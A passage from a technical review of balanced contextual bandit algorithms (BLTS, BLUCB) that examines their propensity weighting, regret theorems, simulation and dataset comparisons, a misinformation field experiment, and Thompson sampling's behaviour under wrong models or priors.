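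A simple alternative is to compute the propensity when the case arrives and store it. *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026) defines the assignment probability as a function of the history up to that case. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (2019) describes a procedure for bandits without contexts. The learner draws many values for each arm from the current posterior and records the share of draws in which each arm has the highest value. It raises very small shares to a minimum, scales down the others, picks an arm at random with the resulting probabilities, and stores them with the arm and the reward. The stored probabilities are exact because the learner applies the minimum before choosing the arm, whereas clipping changes only the weights. Storing them also saves computation, because BLTS as Dimakopoulou and colleagues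 wrote it recomputes the weights of all the chosen arm's observations in every round.

In *Battling the Coronavirus 'Infodemic' Among Social Media Users in Kenya and Nigeria*, Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey (2022) used a version of BLTS in a survey experiment that tested 40 combinations of measures against misinformation through a Facebook Messenger chatbot. They assigned the first batch of about 2,300 participants uniformly, so that the first model had enough data, and then updated the model after roughly every 800 participants. For each new participant, the system calculated assignment probabilities from the person's characteristics, with a minimum of 1/400 for each treatment, and drew a treatment accordingly. They chose BLTS partly because it had done better than alternatives under misspecification in simulations by the researchers who proposed it, and partly because known, positive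 probabilities make the data more useful for later analysis.

### BLUCB and its estimated propensities

BLUCB uses the same weighted formulas but chooses arms by LinUCB's rule, with √(xᵀV(θ̂ₐ)x) as the standard deviation. Because this rule is deterministic, the chosen arm always had a propensity of 1, and weighting by exact propensities would change nothing. Dimakopoulou and colleagues instead treat the order in which the contexts arrived as random. They fit a multinomial logistic regression, which predicts the probability of each of several categories, to the past contexts and chosen arms. The predicted probability replaces the propensity. For example, if visitors of a certain kind saw an article in 30% of past cases, because it had the highest score only some of the time, each of those observations gets a weight of about 3.3.

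BLUCB's weights depend on its assignment rule having changed over time. Suppose the rule stops changing and assigns contexts on one side of a straight boundary to arm A and the rest to arm B. As these assignments make up more of the data, a logistic regression can predict the chosen arm almost perfectly. The estimated propensities of the chosen arms and the corresponding weights then approach 1, and BLUCB behaves like LinUCB. The regression also predicts a small positive probability for an arm in regions where it never had the highest score, but there are no observations of that arm there to weight. The regression model may be misspecified as well, a risk BLTS avoids by calculating propensities from its own assignment rule.

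### Other weights and other models

Balancing does not have to use propensities. Dimakopoulou and colleagues mention approximate residual balancing, which looks directly for weights that make an arm's average context resemble the overall average x̄. It chooses the weights w that minimise

(1 − ζ)‖w‖² + ζ‖x̄ − Xₐᵀw‖∞²,

where the weights add up to 1 and none is negative or larger than nₐ^(−2/3), with nₐ the arm's number of observations. The first term favours even weights, which keeps the variance low. The second is the square of the largest remaining difference in any feature, and ζ sets the balance between the two.

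Weights that balance the average context can still leave the distribution of contexts unbalanced. In the three-context example, the arm has 800, 800 and 100 observations at contexts 0, 1 and 2. The most even weights that bring its average context to 1 give the three contexts 15%, 69% and 15% of the total, rather than a third each. The fitted line then predicts 3.31 at context 2, compared with 2.77 for direct regression and 3.67 for inverse propensity weighting. Adding x² to the features the weights must balance would restore equal shares.

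The 2017 version of the paper also considers other reward models, including a generalised random forest, which averages many decision trees and can fit curves that a linear model misses. The learner can weight a forest by copying each observation in proportion to its weight or by adding the propensities as a feature. Another model is the LASSO, a linear regression whose penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero. The LASSO has no simple variance formula, so the learner fits it to many random resamples of the data (the bootstrap) and uses the spread of the predictions. Dimakopoulou and colleagues argue that leaving out irrelevant features early on makes the assignment rule simpler and the propensities less extreme, so the data are easier to learn from.

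### Does balancing prolong exploration?

Dimakopoulou and colleagues claim that balancing lowers the estimated precision of the reward models, so the learner explores for longer and its estimates become more robust. Uneven weights make an estimate noisier, but the width of the learner's draws depends on the variance it calculates, and the formula for V(θ̂ₐ) does not fully reflect the extra noise.

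The three-context example shows the difference. Suppose that the rewards have noise with variance σ², ignore the ridge penalty, and use the average of the squared residuals in the formula, counting only noise. The variance of the arm's prediction, in thousandths of σ², is then:

| Context | Direct regression | Weighted fit, by the BLTS formula | Weighted fit, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.15 | 1.47 | 1.28 |
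| 1 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 3.85 | 1.47 | 7.12 |

At context 2, where the learner seldom chooses the arm, weighting nearly doubles the actual variance, but the formula gives a variance 2.6 times smaller than for direct regression. The formula counts an observation with a weight of 10 as ten observations, and the residuals only partly offset this. The learner would therefore draw from a narrower distribution and, for a given estimate below another arm's, explore less.

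Misspecification widens the draws somewhat because it adds to the residuals. If the example has no noise, so that all residuals come from fitting a line to a curve, the average weighted squared residual rises from 0.14 to 0.39. The estimated variance at context 2 is still about 40% lower than with direct regression. The claim is more accurate for an arm that the learner chooses mainly at extreme contexts. With propensities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.8 and residuals that come only from noise, weighting raises the estimated variance by 17% on average over the population.

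Whether balancing prolongs exploration therefore depends on the data and on how the learner calculates the variance. Dimakopoulou and colleagues also allow the learner to calculate it with the bootstrap, which refits the weighted model to resampled data. The resulting variance would reflect the noise from a few heavily weighted observations, so their claim that balancing prolongs exploration is more plausible for that version.

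### What the regret theorem proves

The theorem for BLTS and BLUCB assumes that realizability holds for every arm's linear model, that the noise is sub-Gaussian, and that the contexts and coefficient vectors have bounded length. Sub-Gaussian means that extreme values are no more likely than under some normal distribution. The theorem doesn't restrict where the contexts come from, and an adversary may even choose them after seeing the earlier arms and rewards.

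For d features, K arms and T cases, each of the following bounds holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

- **BLTS:** R(T) = Õ(d√(KT^(1+ε)/ε)), with α = √(log(1/δ)/ε).
- **BLUCB:** R(T) = Õ(√(TdK)), with α = √(log(TK/δ)).

The symbol Õ means "at most of this order, ignoring logarithmic factors", and ε is a small positive constant. Both bounds grow more slowly than T if ε is below 1, so the average regret per case tends to zero.

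Agrawal and Goyal proved a bound of order d^(3/2)√T for LinTS with one coefficient vector shared by all arms. Dimakopoulou and colleagues consider their own bounds equivalent to the best known bounds for the unweighted algorithms, apart from a factor of √K that comes from estimating a separate vector for every arm. They acknowledge that their bounds are not the best possible for contextual bandits in general, and say they aimed for better performance in practice with a basic guarantee.

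The proof for BLTS first shows that each prediction xᵀθ̂ₐ is within the order of √d times sₐ(x) of the true expected reward, where sₐ(x) = √(xᵀBₐ⁻¹x) measures the uncertainty at context x. It then shows that the random draws stay close to the predictions. If both hold, an arm can win the draw only if the regret from choosing it, the gap between its true reward and the best arm's, is at most a multiple of the sum of the two arms' uncertainties. The last step adds up these uncertainties over time. Every pull reduces the chosen arm's uncertainty, so the total for the chosen arms grows only like √(dKT), up to logarithms. The proof uses an argument by Agrawal and Goyal to bound the best arm's uncertainty by that of the chosen arm, and this argument introduces the extra T^ε.

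The proof multiplies each context and each noise term by the square root of the weight, then applies a standard result for unweighted regression. It requires only that every weight lies between 1 and 1/γ and is fixed before the reward arrives, so it would also work if the learner chose weights at random within that range. The theorem therefore shows that balancing does not worsen the known order of regret when the model is correct. It gives no evidence that balancing improves anything, and it does not cover misspecified models.

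The theorem does not quite match the algorithms. The proof fixes each weight once, but BLTS recalculates old weights from later posteriors, which depend on the rewards being weighted. For BLUCB, the proof covers a more complicated variant in which a master procedure selects the observations each estimate can use.

The bound for BLTS also has a gap. Agrawal and Goyal's argument requires the best arm's draw to exceed its true expected reward reasonably often. The prediction can be too low by √d times the uncertainty, so they widen the draws by a factor that grows with √d. But the α in the BLTS theorem does not depend on d. *On Frequentist Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling* (2020) constructs examples in which LinTS without this widening has regret proportional to T for a time that grows exponentially with d. These examples concern LinTS and require noise or a prior that differs from what the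 algorithm assumes, so they do not refute the BLTS theorem. However, *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling* (Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues, 2026) still describes the widening as a requirement of existing analyses, and its own bound is of order d^(3/2)√T log T.

Kim, Kim and Paik (2021), in *Doubly Robust Thompson Sampling with Linear Payoffs*, changed the estimator and obtained a regret bound that grows more slowly with d. After each round, they use the doubly robust correction to assign every arm a substitute reward, so the regression can use the contexts of all arms. An arm that was not chosen gets its predicted reward, based on a preliminary estimate of the coefficients. The chosen arm gets its predicted reward plus the prediction error divided by the arm's exact propensity given the history. If the arm that wins the draw has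 too small a propensity, the algorithm draws again, because clipping the propensity would bias the substitute rewards. The regret is of order d√T for many common distributions of contexts. Like the BLTS theorem, this result assumes realizability, but it also requires contexts to be independent over time.

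## What have experiments with balanced bandits found?

BLTS, which combines balancing with randomised assignment, performed best in the simulation and in the large dataset comparison that its inventors published. A later, larger study by other researchers found that nearly deterministic algorithms without weights did best. But it did not compare the same assignment rule with and without weights, so it offers little evidence about balancing. In a field experiment in Kenya and Nigeria, a version of BLTS did not measurably improve on uniform random assignment.

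### A simulation with misleading starting data

Dimakopoulou and colleagues ran all four linear algorithms in their simulation with the narrow starting region. Arm 0's expected reward is u = ½(x₁+1)² + ½(x₂+1)², arm 1's is 1 and arm 2's is 2 − u, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. Arm 2 is best inside a circle of radius √2 around (−1, −1), and arm 0 is best outside it. Arm 1 is never better than both. The starting cases lie near the centre of the circle, where arm 2 looks best.

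Each run lasted 10,000 cases. In the well-specified version, the reward models included the squares of the features. In the misspecified version, they included only the features themselves. The table gives the share of runs in which each algorithm found the optimal assignment:

| Algorithm | Balancing | Randomised | Well specified | Misspecified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | no | no | 51% | 29% |
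| LinTS | no | yes | 84% | 39% |
| BLUCB | yes | no | 79% | 30% |
| BLTS | yes | yes | 92% | 58% |

When the model is well specified, either remedy alone achieves most of the gain from using both. Compared with LinUCB, randomisation adds 33 percentage points, balancing adds 28, and the two together add 41. When the model is misspecified, most of the gain requires both remedies. Balancing alone adds 1 point and randomisation alone adds 10, but together they add 29.

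This pattern makes sense because a few pulls of arm 0 outside the starting region are enough to determine the curve if the model can represent it, and either remedy speeds this up. A straight-line model has to compromise between the old observations and the new ones, so the new ones need extra weight, and the learner has to pull arm 0 sometimes to get new observations to weight.

BLUCB may have gained almost nothing under misspecification because linear reward models divide the contexts along straight lines, and BLUCB's estimated propensities then approach 1 and its weights become nearly equal. In the well-specified version, the boundary is a circle, which a logistic regression on the two original features cannot reproduce, so the weights would keep some effect. Dimakopoulou and colleagues do not say whether their logistic regression included the squares of those features.

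With a well-specified model, LinUCB found the optimal assignment after 240 observations and BLUCB after 110, while LinTS and BLTS needed only a few. With a misspecified model, BLTS needed 20. These counts must come from successful runs only, since 42% of the misspecified BLTS runs had not found the optimal assignment after 10,000 observations.

Dimakopoulou and colleagues do not report the number of runs. If there were 100 runs per algorithm, the difference between LinTS and BLTS would have a standard error of about 5 points in the well-specified version and 7 in the misspecified one. The 8-point gap in the well-specified version could then be due to chance, but the 19-point gap in the misspecified version probably would not be.

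### What "optimal" means for a linear model

No linear reward model can reproduce the circle, so the optimal assignment in the misspecified version has to mean something weaker. Expanding the square gives

½(x + 1)² = ½x² + x + ½.

For a standard normal x, the square x² is uncorrelated with x, so the best linear approximation replaces ½x² by its mean, ½. The whole expression becomes x + 1. Adding the two features gives the best linear approximations for the three arms:

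- **Arm 0:** 2 + x₁ + x₂
- **Arm 1:** 1
- **Arm 2:** −(x₁ + x₂)

These lines predict the highest reward for arm 0 where x₁ + x₂ is above −1 and for arm 2 where it is below. At the point (−3, −3), they predict −4 for arm 0 and 6 for arm 2, so the learner picks arm 2. The true expected rewards are 4 for arm 0 and −2 for arm 2, so the learner loses 6 in expected reward.

Dimakopoulou and colleagues call their target the "(constrained) optimal assignment", which suggests the best assignment among linear rules. The best linear approximations do not quite achieve that. Among contexts with the sum s, the average of u is (s/2 + 1)² + ½. Arm 0 is therefore better on average when s is above −0.59, and again when it is below −3.41. A rule with a single cut-off should place it at −0.59 and not at −1. The average rewards over standard normal contexts are:

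| Rule | Average reward per case |
|---|---|
| Always arm 2, as the starting data suggest | 0 |
| Always arm 1 | 1 |
| Always arm 0 | 2 |
| Arm 0 above a sum of −1, arm 2 below | 2.18 |
| Arm 0 above a sum of −0.59, arm 2 below | 2.21 |
| True optimum | 2.36 |

Most of the available reward comes from correcting the early estimates that favour arm 2. A learner that follows the best linear approximations exactly still loses about 0.18 per case, or nearly 1,800 over a full run.

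The definition of success also affects the comparison between weighted and unweighted algorithms. A learner that uses direct regression fits arm 0 mostly on contexts above its cut-off and arm 2 mostly on contexts below it. If we ignore exploration, such fits are consistent with a cut-off near −0.1, where the average reward is about 2.16. LinTS could therefore settle far from the cut-off of −1 and lose almost no reward. Dimakopoulou and colleagues do not say how closely an assignment had to match the target, and they report no regret for this simulation. Some of the 19-point gap may reflect their choice of target.

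### The comparison on 300 datasets

The same researchers then turned 300 classification datasets from the public library OpenML into bandit problems. A dataset's features serve as the context and its classes as the arms. The reward is 1 if the learner picks the correct class and 0 otherwise, and the learner sees only that number. Because the dataset contains the correct class for every row, they can calculate exactly how much reward the learner lost.

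The extended version of the paper, which Dimakopoulou and colleagues released in 2017, counts the datasets on which each algorithm lost less reward than another:

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLTS against LinTS | 233 | 58 | 9 |
| BLUCB against LinUCB | 185 | 56 | 59 |
| LinTS against LinUCB | 180 | 96 | 24 |
| BLTS against BLUCB | 191 | 92 | 17 |
| LinTS against BLUCB | 149 | 130 | 21 |
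| BLTS against ILTCB | 222 | 60 | 18 |

ILTCB (short for "ILOVETOCONBANDITS") is an algorithm that searches directly for a good policy instead of fitting a reward model. Here balancing helps with and without randomisation, and randomisation helps with and without balancing. Dimakopoulou and colleagues also conclude from the fifth row that balancing cannot make up for deterministic assignment. The evidence for that is weak, because a gap of at least 19 wins among 279 decided datasets would occur about a quarter of the time if the two algorithms were equally good.

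The lead of BLTS over LinTS is far too large for chance alone, but the counts probably exaggerate it for several reasons:

- A win counts however small it is. Of the 300 datasets, 210 have at most 1,000 rows, and on a dataset of 100 rows one extra correct choice makes a winner.
- The datasets are not independent. More than 50 belong to a single series (their names all begin with "fri_c"), and others, such as "abalone" and "letter", appear twice.
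- The balanced algorithms had more settings to choose from. The researchers tried three values of the multiplier α for every linear algorithm, and for BLTS and BLUCB also four values of the clipping threshold γ. If they kept the best result on each dataset, as their description suggests, BLTS had twelve attempts and LinTS three.

The counts also leave open how much reward balancing saved on a typical dataset.

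### Weighted and unweighted fits to the same data

*Risk Minimization from Adaptively Collected Data* (2021) fits weighted and unweighted models to the same logs. This isolates the effect of the weights, which is hard to do when two bandits run separately and learn from different data. The experiment used 51 OpenML datasets with fewer than 60 features. An ε-greedy bandit, which usually picks the arm with the highest prediction but picks at random with probability ε, collected 100,000 observations from each dataset.

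At case t, ε was t^(−1/3), which fell to about 2% by the end. With two arms, the less favoured arm then had a propensity of about 1%, so the final weights reached about 93. The researchers fitted ridge regression, the LASSO and a decision tree, each with seven weighting schemes, and measured the squared prediction error on 1,000 new cases with arms chosen uniformly at random. They repeated the whole procedure 64 times.

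Full inverse propensity weights clearly beat equal weights for ridge regression, and the gap was larger for the LASSO. They also beat milder weights, such as the square root of the inverse propensity. For decision trees, all the weighting schemes performed about equally well. The results were similar when a bandit with tree models collected the data.

This is stronger evidence than the 300-dataset comparison that the weights themselves improve a misspecified linear fit. But the test drew arms uniformly at random, which is the distribution the weights aim to reproduce. The experiment also did not measure regret, and a smaller average error does not necessarily reduce regret.

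The result for trees suggests that a better model can make the weights unnecessary. The 2017 version of Dimakopoulou and colleagues' paper gives a related example that varies the reward model but not the weights. Only two of the ten context features, x₁ and x₂, affect the rewards. The expected reward is x₁ for arm 0 and −x₁ for arm 1. For arm 2, it is 1 more than the larger of these if x₂ is positive and 1 less than the smaller if x₂ is negative. Thompson sampling had lower regret over 5,000 cases with a generalised random forest than with ridge regression or the LASSO, even though both linear models included squares and products of the features.

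Another simulation in the same paper shows that the choice of fitting method can matter even when the linear model is well specified. Of 102 features, 2 determined which of three arms was best, 51 raised or lowered all arms' rewards equally, and 49 had no effect on rewards. The researchers chose these numbers so that ridge regression and the LASSO predicted equally well from 1,000 randomly assigned cases. In a bandit with 1,000 cases, the LASSO had clearly lower regret than ridge regression, which fits the researchers' argument for leaving out irrelevant features early on.

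### The bake-off

Bietti, Agarwal and Langford (2018), in *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*, compared a wider range of algorithms on 525 OpenML datasets and eight others. They used Vowpal Wabbit, which updates a model slightly after each observation instead of refitting it. Unlike Dimakopoulou and colleagues, they counted only statistically significant wins.

Part of the study tested three ways of learning from randomised choices. Plain inverse propensity scoring assigns the chosen arm its observed loss divided by its propensity and every other arm a loss of zero, then trains a classifier to pick the arm with the lowest estimated loss. The doubly robust version starts from a model's predictions and corrects only the prediction for the chosen arm. Importance-weighted regression, like balancing, fits a reward model with inverse propensity weights, which it calculates from the exact propensity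 at the time of each choice.

The comparison covered ε-greedy and bagging, an approximation of Thompson sampling. Bagging keeps several models, each trained on a different random resample of the data, and chooses an arm according to how many of the models favour it. These are the significant wins and losses of importance-weighted regression when losses are coded as −1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one:

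| Assignment rule | Against plain inverse propensity scoring | Against doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| Bagging | 84–25 | 58–30 |
| ε-greedy | 149–16 | 164–9 |

With losses coded as 0 and 1, importance-weighted regression again won all four comparisons. Bietti and colleagues suggest that it did well because regression is easier to solve than the classification problem that the other two methods create, and because Vowpal Wabbit handles large weights well in regression. Neither reason concerns the bias that balancing corrects. All three methods use propensities, so the result shows that weighted regression is a good way to use them but doesn't test whether using them is better than ignoring them.

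The two best algorithms overall use unweighted regression and choose at random only to break ties. One is the optimistic version of RegCB, a method that includes LinUCB as a special case. The other is a greedy algorithm that always picks the arm with the best prediction. Bietti and colleagues selected settings on 200 datasets and tested them on the other 330, where they tuned only the learning rate. With the −1/0 coding, optimistic RegCB had 49 more significant wins than losses against bagging and 68 more against ε-greedy. For the greedy algorithm, the margins were 50 and 54. Optimistic RegCB had only 7 more significant wins than losses against the greedy algorithm.

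A deterministic algorithm can still explore if the contexts are varied enough, which is the usual explanation for why greedy learning succeeds. Bietti and colleagues add that noise from the step-by-step updates and random tie-breaking may have helped. How the losses are coded also matters. If every prediction starts at zero and losses are 0 or 1, an untried arm has the lowest possible predicted loss, so even a greedy learner tries it.

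The study also includes one fairly direct test of randomisation without weights. RegCB has a second version that uses the same unweighted regression as the optimistic version but chooses uniformly among all arms that could plausibly be the best. On the 324 held-out datasets with a single correct class, the optimistic version did significantly better than the randomised one on 23 and significantly worse on 16 with the −1/0 coding. With the 0/1 coding, it did significantly better on 38 and significantly worse on 15. Randomisation did slightly worse here, but a uniform choice among all plausible arms explores more than Thompson sampling does, because it tries a barely plausible arm as often as a promising one.

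### Why the two studies disagree about randomisation

LinTS beat LinUCB on 180 datasets and lost on 96, while the deterministic algorithms did best in the bake-off. The kind of data explains little of this difference, since both studies used OpenML and about 80% of the datasets in each had only two classes. Exploration did slightly better on the bake-off's datasets with more classes. On the 89 held-out datasets with at least three classes, the greedy algorithm still beat bagging by a margin of 22, but it trailed Cover-NU, a randomised algorithm derived from ILTCB, by 6.

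The 'bake-off' algorithm closest to BLTS is bagging with importance-weighted regression, a version of Thompson sampling, but the two differ more than their descriptions suggest. In the main comparison with the −1/0 coding, bagging explored and balanced little because it used only four models. Apart from ties, an arm's propensity could only be a multiple of one quarter, and an arm that none of the four models favoured had no chance of being chosen. No weight could exceed about 4, whereas BLTS with γ = 0.1 allows weights up to 10.

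The deterministic algorithms also differed between the two studies. Dimakopoulou and colleagues tried multipliers of 1, 2 and 4 for LinUCB and BLUCB, but 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for the Thompson sampling algorithms. In the bake-off, RegCB did best with the smallest of three settings, which gives the narrowest confidence intervals and makes the algorithm almost greedy. LinUCB may have done badly in the earlier study because even its smallest multiplier made it explore too much, not because it was deterministic.

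Tuning alone can change the ranking. When Bietti and colleagues gave every algorithm its best settings on each dataset, bagging overtook the greedy algorithm, by a margin of 22 with the −1/0 coding and 75 with the 0/1 coding. With these settings, Cover-NU beat all the others under the −1/0 coding. Cover-NU had 18 combinations of settings to choose from, bagging 9, optimistic RegCB 3 and the greedy algorithm 1. Some of the improvement may reflect a real need for different settings on different data, but the best of many noisy results also tends to look better than the best of a few. This effect would have helped BLTS too.

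The two studies also count wins differently. The test that Bietti and colleagues used counts a win only if the gap in error rates is large enough. For two algorithms that each pick the wrong class about 30% of the time, the gap must be about 3.4 percentage points on a dataset of 1,000 rows and about 11 points on 100 rows. Most comparisons in the bake-off therefore showed no significant difference. Against ε-greedy, for example, the greedy algorithm had 59 wins, 6 losses and 259 undecided cases on the 324 datasets. Many of BLTS's 233 wins over LinTS might also be undecided under this test.

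The bake-off also casts doubt on the 222–60 result against ILTCB. Cover-NU differs from a related algorithm, Cover, mainly in never trying arms that none of its policies favour. With the −1/0 coding, Cover-NU beat Cover on 159 datasets and lost on 10. ILTCB as Dimakopoulou and colleagues ran it may have explored too much, as Cover did, which would make it a weak baseline.

*A Practical Algorithm for Feature-Rich, Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2026) tests LinUCB, LinTS and several newer methods on four OpenML datasets, but it lists no balanced algorithm among its baselines, so it does not settle whether balancing helps. LinUCB did well on three of the datasets, where straight lines separate the classes fairly well, and so did SquareCB, which chooses arms at random with probabilities that depend on their predicted rewards. On those datasets, a suitable linear model seems to have mattered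 more than whether the assignment was random.

### A field experiment in Kenya and Nigeria

The misinformation experiment by Offer-Westort and colleagues tested a version of BLTS on people instead of stored datasets. The outcome was a score for how carefully participants shared posts. It equalled half the number of times they said they would share a true post, minus the number of times they said they would share a false one. The algorithm assigned treatments to the 4,761 participants in the first stage.

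The average score was −0.445. Offer-Westort and colleagues estimate that uniform random assignment would have produced −0.456, a difference of 0.011 with a standard error of 0.033 (p = 0.743). They suggest the algorithm may have followed false leads early on.

The experiment had little chance of detecting a benefit. Nearly half of these participants belonged to the first batch, which received treatments uniformly at random anyway. The treatments also had small effects. In the second stage, with 10,531 new participants, the most successful single treatment, a message that prompted people to think about accuracy, raised the score by 0.066 compared with no treatment. Even perfect assignment in the first stage could hardly have produced a difference much larger than the uncertainty of the estimate.

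The comparison also leaves out LinTS, so it cannot show what the weights contributed. Before using BLTS, the researchers simulated the alternatives with a model fitted to their first batch and found an advantage for BLTS, as the original study had. They warn that LinTS or LinUCB may do better in other settings. Their result is not an independent replication, because Susan Athey co-wrote both studies.

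The adaptive data did help the researchers find useful treatments. They used the first stage to select the accuracy message and Facebook's tips for spotting false news. In the second stage, the accuracy message reduced intentions to share false posts by 2.3 percentage points, or 4.9%. A policy that gave each person whichever of the two treatments seemed better for them reduced those intentions by an estimated 3.3 points, significantly more than giving everyone the accuracy message. The researchers had not registered this policy in advance. They built it with a causal forest, which estimates how treatment effects vary between people, rather than with the linear model that BLTS used for assignment.

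*Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) reanalyses the data from both stages with a method that drops a treatment once the evidence rules it out as the best. Three of the eight treatments remained at the end: the accuracy message, the Facebook tips and a pledge. The pledge may have remained because there was too little data to rule it out, as Offer-Westort and colleagues did not include it in the second stage.

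### What classification datasets cannot show

Researchers can calculate regret exactly on datasets with known answers, but these datasets leave out several of the problems that balanced bandits are meant to solve. Both large studies shuffled the rows, so early cases differed from later ones only by chance. The comparisons therefore do not test the situation in Dimakopoulou and colleagues' simulation, where the first 50 cases came from one small region. Bietti and colleagues name the lack of change over time as a key limitation of their study.

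The rewards are also unusual because, in most of these datasets, exactly one arm has a reward of 1 and the others have 0. With two classes, a wrong choice therefore reveals the other arm's reward. On a news site, by contrast, a visitor might have clicked on several of the available articles or on none.

Regret also does not measure how useful the collected data are for other purposes. Bietti and colleagues used the logs from each algorithm to estimate how well a policy of uniformly random choices would have done, whose true value they could calculate exactly. The estimates were good with logs from ε-greedy but poor with logs from the greedy algorithm, optimistic RegCB and Cover-NU, because these three concentrated on a few promising arms. An organisation that wants to evaluate other policies later may accept some extra regret in return for better data.

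Finally, the differences between arms are much larger in classification data than in many applications. In a dataset with two equally common classes, the reward for the right choice is 1 higher than for the wrong one, which is twice the standard deviation of an arm's reward. In the Kenya and Nigeria experiment, the accuracy message raised the score by about 5% of the standard deviation between participants. With effects that small, the extra noise from large weights can easily hide the differences between arms, so balancing may not help in such applications even if it does on classification data.

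## Does random choice protect against a wrong model?

Random choice gives a bandit only partial protection against a wrong model. It provides the known propensities required for weighting, and it occasionally selects arms that look poor, which can correct estimates that are too low. Under Thompson sampling, the propensities of these arms shrink as the posterior narrows, and with a wrong model the posterior can narrow around a wrong answer. A minimum probability for every arm ensures that they are still sampled, but a wrong model may still produce wrong estimates from the resulting data.

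### How the exploration runs out

Suppose two arms have estimated rewards of 1 and 2, each with a posterior standard deviation of 0.5. Thompson sampling then picks the arm with the lower estimate with probability of about 8%. If both standard deviations halve, the probability falls to 0.2%. If they halve again, it falls below one in 100 million.

Exploration does not usually end so abruptly, because an arm with few pulls keeps a wide distribution. In *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, Fan and Glynn (2021) cite a limit theorem from their other work that applies to a bandit without contexts whose rewards are normal with variance 1. It implies that Thompson sampling pulls an inferior arm about (2/Δ²) log T times in T cases, where Δ is the difference between its mean and the best arm's. If Δ is 0.5, that is about 74 pulls in the first 10,000 cases and 111 in the first million. In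 a contextual bandit, so few pulls would also have to cover the whole range of contexts.

Such sparing exploration keeps expected regret low if the model is correct, but it leaves little margin for bad luck. Fan and Glynn prove that for algorithms with the lowest possible expected regret, the probability of regret above x falls only about as fast as 1/x, so very large regret is rare but not negligible. The most likely cause is unusually low rewards from the best arm's first few pulls.

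A wrong assumption about the noise makes this worse. Suppose the algorithm assumes that rewards have variance σ², but the true variance is σ₀². With two arms, the probability that the worse arm receives more than x pulls falls like x^(−σ²/σ₀²). If the true variance is four times the assumed one, a 10,000-fold increase in x makes this event only ten times less likely. The expected regret then grows roughly like T^(3/4) or faster, instead of like log T. Fan and Glynn derive this for an upper-confidence-bound algorithm and state that it also holds for Thompson sampling. Rewards that depend on earlier rewards have a similar effect. For upper-confidence-bound algorithms, Fan and Glynn develop a remedy that explores more than the theory for the assumed model recommends.

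### Wrong priors and inexact beliefs

A learner can also start with too little confidence in the true model. Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, studied a learner with two arms and two models of the rewards, one of which is true. If the learner initially gives the true model probability p, its worst-case regret over T cases is of the order of √(T/p). Lowering p from 50% to 0.5% therefore makes the worst-case regret about ten times larger, but the average regret per case still tends to zero as T grows.

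This reassurance depends on p staying fixed as T grows. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) gives an example in which p does not stay fixed. Safe arms succeed half of the time and risky arms may succeed three quarters of the time, but the prior gives that possibility a probability of only 1/T² for each risky arm. With a fixed number of arms, the probability that Thompson sampling ever tries a risky arm is of order 1/T, so the learner loses a constant amount per case. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) points out that the usual regret guarantees rule this out by assuming a vague prior.

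There is also an upper limit on the damage from a slightly wrong prior. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (2021) shows that over H cases, the expected loss from using the wrong prior is at most

2H² · TV · B,

where TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors give to any event, and B is the largest possible difference between the arms' mean rewards. Since no learner can lose more than HB, the bound is useful only if TV is below 1/(2H). For 100 cases, that is 0.5%.

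Even with a good prior, the learner may have to approximate its posterior, and small errors can raise its regret. Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, simulated two arms with mean rewards of 0.6 and 0.5 and a prior that favoured the worse arm. When they multiplied the standard deviation of the posterior draws by 0.3, the learner mostly stayed with the worse arm. When they multiplied it by 4.5, the learner explored too much. Both versions had higher regret over 100 cases than exact Thompson sampling. *An Adaptive Control Approach to Treatment Selection for Substance Use Disorders* (2025) reports a similar failure for one type of simulated patient. The learner's posterior narrowed too early, possibly because the method ignored uncertainty about some parameters.

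Phan and colleagues prove that an error in approximating the posterior can make regret proportional to T even if the error stays small throughout. If the error consists of avoiding the best arm, some forced exploration can repair it. The learner picks an arm uniformly at random with a probability, such as 1/t, that shrinks to zero slowly enough for its sum over all cases to be infinite. The exact posterior then concentrates on the best arm, and the approximation must do so too. Forced exploration does not help if the approximation keeps giving a worse arm a constant share of the draws.

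### Two arms and two wrong models

Forced exploration, as a remedy, relies on a correct reward model. In *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, Dai, Chen and Qian analyse Thompson sampling when every model the learner considers may be wrong. Their simplest setting has no contexts, two arms and two candidate models, A and B. Each model specifies a mean reward for each arm, so a reward from one arm also changes the learner's prediction for the other. The learner draws a model according to the models' current probabilities and picks the arm with the higher mean reward under that model.

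Drawing models at random produces exploration only if the models disagree about which arm is best. If both models rank the same arm first, the learner never tries the other arm, even if it is better.

Suppose instead that arm 1 is best under model A and arm 2 under model B. Let π be the learner's probability for A, and let S = log(π/(1 − π)) be the log-odds. After each case, Bayes' rule adds to S the logarithm of a ratio, the likelihood of the observed reward under A divided by its likelihood under B. For normal rewards with variance 1, the average addition after a pull of arm i is

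Δᵢ = ½ [ (gᵢ − bᵢ)² − (gᵢ − aᵢ)² ],

where gᵢ is the arm's true mean and aᵢ and bᵢ are the means under A and B. This drift is positive if A's prediction for the arm is closer to the truth, and negative if B's is. The learner picks arm 1 with probability π, so the expected change in S is

π Δ₁ + (1 − π) Δ₂.

The signs of the two drifts determine what happens in the long run. In the table, "gap" means the difference between the arms' true means.

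| Regime | Drifts | Long-run beliefs | Long-run regret per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confirming | Δ₁ > 0 > Δ₂ | Certainty about A or about B, depending on chance | Zero or the full gap |
| Uniform dominance | Both have the same sign | Certainty about the model that fits both arms better | Zero if that model ranks the better arm first, otherwise the full gap |
| Self-defeating | Δ₁ < 0 < Δ₂ | Permanent fluctuation | The gap times the worse arm's share of pulls |

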